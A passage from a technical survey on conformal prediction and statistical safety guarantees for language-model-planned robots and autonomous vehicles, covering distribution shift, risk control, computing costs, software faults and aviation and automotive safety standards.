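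Ren and colleagues tested this with a real robot arm that sorted toy food, with a target of 75% correct plans. In 50 trials, the plan was correct 76% of the time and the arm completed the task 74% of the time. Without help, it completed the task 38% of the time. The robot asked for help at 58% of the steps and at least once in 92% of the trials, so most of the improvement depended on frequent questions. With a simpler rule, tuned to the same rate of correct plans, the robot asked at 72% of the steps and in every trial. When the team replaced the language model with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards certain letters, the plans still met the target but the robot asked for help more often.

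### New buildings and changed tasks

KnowNo's guarantee assumes that new tasks come from the same distribution as the calibration tasks. *ENCP* (Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra, 2026) tested what happens in new buildings, using four models that follow written directions through photographed interiors. Its method scores each route by its worst step and enlarges the set of candidate actions when the model is unsure. It aims to keep the correct action in the set at every step.

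When calibration and test routes came from the same pool, average coverage of whole routes over 300 random splits was within 0.2 percentage points of the target. When the team calibrated in familiar buildings and tested in new ones, coverage fell below the target in five of six combinations of model and dataset.

Coverage of single steps stayed above the target in the new buildings, but this is a much weaker result than covering whole routes. For DUET, one of the four models, the sets contained the correct action at 96.5% of steps, against a target of 90%. If misses were independent, a six-step route would have no misses only 81% of the time. The sets were also large, averaging 6.7 actions. Ordinary calibration on single steps produced sets that averaged 2.6 actions and covered 85.4% of steps.

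Prediction sets without a valid guarantee can still help an agent decide when to ask for help. DUET alone reached the goal on 71.2% of routes in new buildings. In a simulation with a helper who always knew the right action, asking only about the largest sets raised this to 76.9%, with questions at 6.4% of steps. Asking at 32.3% of steps raised it to 91.1%, and asking whenever the set had more than one action, which happened at 68.7% of steps, raised it to 98.8%. Feliren and colleagues chose the set-size cutoffs using the test routes, and real helpers make mistakes. They also note that each intervention changes the model's next inputs, so the measured coverage doesn't apply to the assisted routes.

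A better model can reduce the number of questions. *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) fine-tunes a small language model with a penalty for wrong actions in the prediction set. The penalty applies mainly when the set already contains the right action, so the model first learns to include that action and then to exclude the others. On simulated tasks in a grid of rooms and objects, with a target of 95%, the share of steps with a question was 9.7%, compared with 12.7% for ordinary fine-tuning. Both versions completed 98.7% of tasks.

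The team then kept the old threshold and changed the map and the objects, replacing keys and boxes with traffic cones, fire hydrants and cars. Over 80 new tasks, the model completed 98.1% and asked at 6.0% of steps, compared with 95.1% and 11.7% for ordinary fine-tuning. No theorem covers this shift. The new map was much smaller, so the tasks may have been easier. That would explain why the robot asked less often than before.

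A TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot with an arm, carried out some of these plans in a miniature city, such as putting a fire hydrant next to a red car. This shows that a physical robot can follow the plans, but the team reports no success rate. KnowNo's 50 trials with a robot arm are therefore stronger evidence about physical performance, though they did not test distribution shift.

### Objections to coverage as a measure of safety

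Researchers disagree about how much safety these guarantees provide. One objection is that an average over time allows misses to cluster. In a flight of a little over eight minutes, a drone could be unsafe for 25 seconds in a row and still meet a 95% average. Cleaveland and colleagues consider the long-run guarantees of ACI too weak for uses such as self-driving cars, and *When Environments Shift* criticises online planners because an average doesn't ensure safety at each moment.

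Dixit and colleagues object in turn that planners calibrated on old recordings can't account for people who change their behaviour around the robot. Both sides have a point. A planner that does allow for such changes may also allow too little.

Guarantees for whole runs also average, but over runs instead of moments. If children dash into the road in 5% of runs, a car could hit the child in every one of them and still meet a 95% target. The earlier results for single classes show that misses can concentrate in this way. But many misses are harmless, such as when a pedestrian leaves the disc by walking away from the car. In the corridor tests, collisions happened only when the other agents were far outside their sets. The collision rate can therefore be well below the miss rate, but the theorem doesn't show by how much.

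Coverage also counts all misses equally, whatever their consequences. Suppose KnowNo's set omits the plastic bowl. If the set contains two other options, the robot asks and the person can stop it, but if it contains only the metal bowl, the robot puts metal in the microwave.

Another weakness is the assumption that a safe path exists, which is less likely to hold under stricter guarantees. Lowering α makes the discs larger, which leaves less room to drive. Lindemann and colleagues describe the resulting "robot freezing problem", in which a robot stops because it rates every path as too uncertain.

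### Controlling the harm directly

Defenders of statistical guarantees reply that the same mathematics can limit harm instead of misses. Conformal risk control, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2022, replaces the count of misses with a loss between 0 and some maximum B. The loss must not rise as the sets grow. The developer chooses the smallest sets for which

(total loss on the n calibration examples + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

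The average loss on new examples is then at most α, if they are exchangeable with the calibration examples. Suppose a language-model agent predicts the possible effects of a command before running it. A prediction set that omits the deletion of a needed file has a loss of 1, and one that omits a harmless effect, such as an unexpected log entry, has a loss of 0.1. With 999 calibration examples and α = 0.02, the total loss on those examples may be at most 0.02 × 1,000 − 1 = 19. This allows 19 missed deletions or 190 harmless misses. The method accounts for how bad each error is, but somebody has to decide that missing a deletion is ten times as bad as missing a log entry.

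Making a planner more cautious may not steadily reduce its loss. For example, a car that brakes too readily may be hit from behind. Learn Then Test (Angelopoulos et al., 2021) can handle such cases. For each candidate setting, it tests the hypothesis that the failure rate is above α, and it accepts only the settings for which it rejects that hypothesis. It also corrects for the number of settings tested, so that with probability at least 1−δ every accepted setting has a failure rate of at most α.

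With this method, a developer can test the whole system and count a run as a failure if the car collides or finds no path, so there is no need to assume that a path always exists. But this requires more data. With 20 candidate settings, a failure limit of 1% and δ = 0.05, a simple correction allows each setting a 0.25% chance of being wrongly accepted. Accepting a setting then takes at least 597 runs without a failure, compared with 299 for a single setting. Old recordings may not be enough because they don't show how people would react to each setting, so the developer needs a realistic simulator or supervised drives.

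Conformal decision theory, which Jordan Lekeufack and colleagues proposed in 2023, does without prediction sets. It adjusts the planner's caution directly after each step, in the same way as the online threshold update:

caution(t+1) = caution(t) + η · (loss(t) − α).

The average loss then approaches α or less over time, even under an arbitrary shift, if enough caution eventually makes the planner safe. The highway car that couldn't drive slower than 20 metres per second may not satisfy this condition. The guarantee is also still an average over time, so the objection to online planners applies here too.

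PAC-Bayes bounds apply to a policy as it is trained. Anirudha Majumdar and colleagues used them in 2018 for robots that choose a policy at random from a learned distribution. With probability at least 1−δ over N training environments, and with costs between 0 and 1, the average cost in new environments is at most

average training cost + √((KL + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N),

where KL is the divergence of the learned distribution from one that the developer fixed before training. With N = 1,000, KL = 5 and δ = 0.05, the second term is 7.8 percentage points. A robot that fails in 3% of its training environments therefore has a guaranteed failure rate of at most 10.8% in new ones. The bound covers the robot's actions and everything that follows from them, including the lack of a safe path, but the new environments must come from the same distribution as the training ones. If the training environments were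 all streets in summer, the 10.8% doesn't apply in winter.

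## What the guarantees cost in set size, labels and computing time

A guarantee that still holds in winter or at night requires larger prediction sets, more data or more computing than one that doesn't. The five approaches differ in which of these they need.

### One car, five approaches

Suppose the car's forecasts of a pedestrian's position are off by up to 90 centimetres by day and up to 190 centimetres at night, with all errors in each range equally likely. A disc with a radius of 85.5 centimetres around the forecast then misses the pedestrian 5% of the time by day and 55% at night, the same rates as the earlier detector. Reducing the miss rate at night to 10% requires a radius of 171 centimetres.

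The developer has 1,000 labelled calibration examples, 100 of them collected at night, and sets α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. The table shows the effect of moving the car to night deliveries. The radii are typical values, because the exact threshold depends on the calibration data.

| Approach | Assumption | Promise | Extra data | Radius at night | Work before use / during use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
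| No correction | Same mix of day and night | PAC | None | 87 cm, misses 54% | Set one threshold / none |
| Better model | The model estimates the spread of its errors correctly at night | PAC | None | 174 cm | Train the estimate / one or more passes through a network |
| Reweighting | Covariate shift, correct weights | PAC | Unlabelled night images | 181 cm | Train a classifier, sample examples / none |
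| Worst case, limited weights | No weight above 10 | PAC | None | 181 cm, also by day | Choose the limit / none |
| Worst case, total variation or KL | Target within the chosen distance | PAC | None | Every position | Choose the distance / none |
| Online correction | True positions arrive promptly | Average over time | Labels during use | 87 cm, rising to about 171 cm | Choose a step size / one addition per forecast |
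| Alarm and fallback | The alarm responds to darkness, and nobody moves faster than 4.5 m/s | Few false alarms on familiar inputs | None | 87 cm, then 450 cm | Calibrate the alarm / score every image |

Reweighting gives more than 171 centimetres because only the 100 night examples count, and the binomial rule leaves 4 of them outside the radius instead of 10. A limit of 10 on the weights gives the same radius without any night images. The rule then allows 4 misses among all 1,000 examples, and these are the same 4 examples because the largest errors all occur at night. By day, however, the car keeps 181 centimetres from forecasts when 81 would be enough.

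Online correction ends closest to the ideal radius but takes many forecasts to get there. If a miss adds 9 centimetres and a hit subtracts 1, the radius averages about 142 centimetres after 20 forecasts. By the time the radius settles, the car has had about eight more misses than a 10% miss rate would give.

### Coverage, confidence and the size of the shift

Strict guarantees add little width to the intervals in this example because the errors have a firm maximum. Real errors often have long tails. Suppose instead that errors along a line follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 50 centimetres, both by day and at night. An interval of 82 centimetres on either side of the forecast would then cover 90% of outcomes in both conditions, so any extra width comes from having limited data.

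With 1,000 examples and no shift, the binomial rule leaves 84 examples outside the interval, which typically extends 86 centimetres on either side. Lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.00001, the value Park and colleagues used in their experiments, leaves 61 outside and widens each side to 93 centimetres. Lowering α from 0.1 to 0.05 instead leaves 38 outside and widens each side to 103 centimetres. Reducing δ 5,000-fold therefore widens the interval less than halving the miss rate α does.

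To tolerate a larger shift, the developer must allow for larger importance weights. If no weight exceeds b, rejection sampling keeps about m/b of m examples. Rejection sampling requires target images, so without them the developer divides α by b instead. The table compares the two methods for 1,000 source examples, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05.

| Largest weight b | Examples kept | Misses allowed among them | Width on either side, with target images | Width on either side, with only the limit b |
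|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 84 | 86 cm | 86 cm |
| 2 | 500 | 38 | 88 cm | 103 cm |
| 5 | 200 | 12 | 92 cm | 124 cm |
| 10 | 100 | 4 | 98 cm | 140 cm |
| 20 | 50 | 1 | 103 cm | 155 cm |
| 33 | 30 | 0 | 107 cm | 165 cm |
| 40 | 25 | No valid threshold | Infinite | Infinite |

The intervals widen gradually, then become infinite when fewer than 29 examples remain. They may stop being useful to a planner sooner, since an interval of 165 centimetres on either side already fills a lane 3.3 metres wide. The middle columns also assume that the developer knows the weights exactly, so estimated weights would give wider intervals.

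Better predictions make the sets smaller without extra calibration labels. Halving the standard deviation would halve every finite width in the table. A better score also helps by fitting the width to each input. In *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to set the margin around each detected object from features such as its size and the detector's confidence. On a small robot computer, the method cut the average interval from 102 pixels to 51 at about 90% coverage.

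Part of that gain came from deliberately accepting lower coverage for large objects in exchange for higher coverage for small ones. On one dataset, coverage was 94.2% for small objects and 84.7% for large ones. That trade might not suit a car if the large vehicle just ahead matters most. For image classification, the team also replaced the exact threshold with an average of five neighbouring scores, three of which lie below the correct rank. This tends to lower the threshold, and coverage was below the 90% target on all five datasets, between 88.0% and 89.9%.

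For a moving robot, wider margins also mean longer routes. On a simulated map with narrow passages, Kumar and colleagues found that a planner without a safety margin succeeded in 72% of runs, with an average path of 31.4 metres. A fixed conformal margin raised success to 85% but lengthened the average path to 36.1 metres. With a learned margin, success was 90% and the average path was 33.7 metres, because the robot kept a wide margin mainly where its surroundings required one.

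### Computing time

Most of the computing time goes to running or retraining models. Full conformal prediction is the extreme case, since it retrains the model for every candidate answer. But Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that its intervals may be narrower than those of split conformal prediction, which has to divide the data.

Wu, Leisen and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Super Learner*, timed full and split conformal prediction on health-survey data, using a combination of six models to predict people's creatinine, a marker of kidney function. The full version took about 25 hours per 100 people, or 15 minutes per prediction. The split version took less than 300 seconds for all 502 people. In simulations the full version was only about four to six times slower, so the gap depends heavily on the task. Fifteen minutes per prediction is far too slow for a car that makes ten forecasts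 a second. Simeone and Romano (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI*, describe split conformal prediction as the variant that needs the least computation.

Once the threshold is fixed, applying it takes almost no time. *Cloud-Native Evaluation-as-a-Service* (2026), which describes a system for monitoring AI models, reports a median of 0.031 milliseconds per prediction set. Detecting drift took much longer. Comparing old and new inputs one feature at a time took about 7 milliseconds for 10 features and 75 for 100. A joint test on 768 features took 458 to 590 milliseconds, in which time a model making ten forecasts a second would make about five. The joint test therefore suits periodic checks better than checks on every input.

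Online correction also takes little computing time, but the amount depends on the software. In *pyconformal*, Manokhin (2026) measured a median of 9.3 microseconds for one step of adaptive conformal inference (ACI) in his own package and 620 microseconds in MAPIE, a widely used alternative. These times are for a model that itself takes no time to run. Both are fast enough for a car. Methods that refit a model of recent errors are far slower. In one simulation in *Online Localized Conformal Prediction* (2026), a full run took 0.01 seconds with ACI and 19.5 seconds with SPCI, which repeatedly refits such a model.

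An ensemble multiplies the computation a model needs. On the robot computer that Kumar and colleagues used, the object detector took about 22 milliseconds per image, and their learned score added 3.5. Five such detectors, run one after another, would take about 110 milliseconds and process nine images a second, compared with 39 for one detector with the learned score. They report that ensembles used about 7.4 times as much energy per image as the learned score.

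Sampling can take just as much computing time. STAC, one of the robot failure detectors that Podolinsky and colleagues compared, needs ten sampled plans from the robot's model for each check. On their physical robot, each set of planned movements lasted only 120 milliseconds. Generating forecasting errors, as in *When Environments Shift*, can also be too slow for real-time planning.

### Deadlines on real vehicles

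Laboratory timings can understate how long a model takes on a vehicle. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) timed five driving models on a vehicle with a deadline of 1.2 seconds. Even with nothing else running, three were more than 10% slower than on the same type of graphics processor in the laboratory. Under full load, three missed the deadline, mostly because display tools were using the processor. Without that load, two still missed it on inference time alone, one by 7 milliseconds. Counting the full delay from input to output, four of the five were too slow. Computing a prediction set would add almost nothing to these times, but running five copies of the model would not fit within the deadline.

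Small computers can handle some monitoring. *SENTIL* (2026) describes a tool that checks a vehicle's behaviour against rules about probabilities over time. During a two-hour drive, it checked 60 rules on a $55 Raspberry Pi 4 computer. The mean time was 9.57 milliseconds and the 99th percentile was 10.71 milliseconds, within the deadline of 11.76 milliseconds.

Average computing time is a poor measure because even one late warning can matter. *MLPerf Automotive* (2025), a benchmark for computers in cars, therefore measures performance on safety-critical tasks by the time within which 99.9% of runs finish. One run in 1,000 is still slower, which means one every 100 seconds for a car that makes ten forecasts a second.

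### Software that loses the guarantee

A theorem applies only if the code follows it, so checking the code is another cost. Manokhin tested 13 software packages and found about 30 faults, 15 of which lowered coverage or broke a risk limit without any warning. The basic split conformal routines in the main packages all worked correctly. Most of the faults were in options, newer methods and tools for time series. (Manokhin has a competing package to promote, but the audit describes the faults in enough detail for others to check.)

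Several software faults would matter to an agent. Two forecasting packages calibrate on two past errors by default, although a 90% interval needs at least nine, and their intervals covered only 63% to 65% of outcomes. Another package limited some classification sets to at most as many labels as there were inputs in the request. Coverage was 89% with five inputs per request but 45% with one, and a robot would usually send one input at a time.

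Tests on stable data can also fail to reveal a fault. MAPIE and another package, TorchCP, keep ACI's level from falling below zero, so the method can't return a full set when one is needed. MAPIE's version missed 10.1% of the time on stable data, close to the 10% target, but 13.7%, 19.8% and 33.4% of the time on three drifting sequences.

Reweighting in TorchCP had the opposite problem, too much coverage, because the code sorted the weights separately from the scores and so matched weights to the wrong examples. Coverage under covariate shift was 98% to 99%, and the sets were 41% to 62% larger than with correct weighting. This is safer than low coverage, but the larger sets would still leave a planner less free space.

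### Operating limits and monitoring in safety documents

Safety regulators ask AI developers for more than a coverage figure. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, wants evidence that a system works safely within its declared operational domain, the conditions for which its developer designed it. Its suggested questions for developers include whether the data are representative, whether tests include abnormal and extreme conditions, and how the operator will detect drift and declining performance after deployment. The delivery car's developer would have to say in advance whether the domain includes night driving.

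These requirements are still developing. EASA published its first proposed rules on trustworthy AI in November 2025, to support the EU's AI Act in aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that public comments closed in March 2026 and that the agency had yet to respond in September. A planned second proposal would apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA released draft guidance that extends to reinforcement learning and operations with no human user present.

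In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) interpret current EASA guidance as requiring complete coverage of the operational domain. "Coverage" here means that the evidence leaves no critical gap in the operating conditions, whereas statistical coverage is how often a prediction set contains the truth. A detector could have 90% statistical coverage with no data from fog.

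Calibrating separately for every combination of conditions is not a realistic way to close the gaps. Ten conditions, such as rain, light and traffic, have almost 10 million combinations if each has five levels. An informative PAC set needs at least 29 labelled examples for each combination, so the developer would need about 283 million examples in total.

Safety rules can also require far lower failure rates than a 90% prediction set provides. Under European rules for large airliners, a catastrophic failure is acceptable only at a rate of around one in a billion flight hours. By the same reasoning as the binomial rule, showing this directly with 95% confidence would take about three billion hours without such a failure. A 90% prediction set can therefore be only one layer of a safe design, alongside independent sensors, conventional checks and human oversight.

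For car makers, ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise even when nothing is broken, such as a camera failing to recognise a person in low sun. It calls for makers to look for conditions that trigger such hazards and to keep watching for new ones once the car is on the road. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adds guidance for AI in road vehicles, including the quality of training data and monitoring during operation. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, calls for a safety case, which is a structured argument that the product is acceptably safe. It also calls for indicators that show during use whether the argument's assumptions still hold, but it doesn't set values they must meet.

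Coverage could serve as one of those indicators. If a safety case assumes that the prediction sets miss at most 10% of the time at night, the maker can track the night-time miss rate and investigate when it rises. The alarms and martingales described earlier serve the same purpose when labels are scarce. EASA's *CoDANN II*, a report written with the company Daedalean, covers out-of-distribution detection, uncertainty estimation and runtime monitoring for a system that spots other aircraft.

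### Evidence from vehicles in use

The most direct evidence would be an operator's record of how often prediction sets missed in normal service, separated by conditions such as day and night. Some research involves industry but still falls short of such a record. In *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025), some of them at Airbus, put conformal margins around the runways that a landing system detects. They present the method as a step towards certification, but their results come from aerial imagery. The driving studies by Contreras, Lindemann, and Binny and Dixit used simulators. The timings from the *Triage* and *SENTIL* vehicles show whether software can keep up on the road, but a system can meet every deadline while its sets miss too often.

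A supervised trial can fill part of the gap. The car drives as before and records its prediction sets without acting on them, and the developer later compares them with where people went. The developer can then apply the binomial rule as a test. With 100 independent crossings at night, the sets must miss no more than 4 times to show, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is at most 10%. Sets with a true miss rate of 5% have only a 44% chance of passing. With 400 crossings, the limit is 29 misses, and the same sets would pass about 98% of the time.

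Once the car starts acting on its prediction sets, pedestrians may react to the change, so the developer needs another supervised trial with the new policy. The crossings should also come from many streets and nights, to keep them close to independent.

Simulators can test events that are too rare or dangerous for a trial, such as a child running out between parked cars. A miss rate measured in a simulator applies only to the simulator, however many runs the developer makes. If the distributions of simulated and real scores differ by a total variation distance of at most 0.05, sets that miss 5% of the time in simulation miss at most 10% of the time on the road. Estimating that distance requires real recordings, which may be scarce for the conditions that matter most. Simeone and Romano review ways to combine a small set of real labels with many synthetic ones, which can reduce how many real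 labels are needed.
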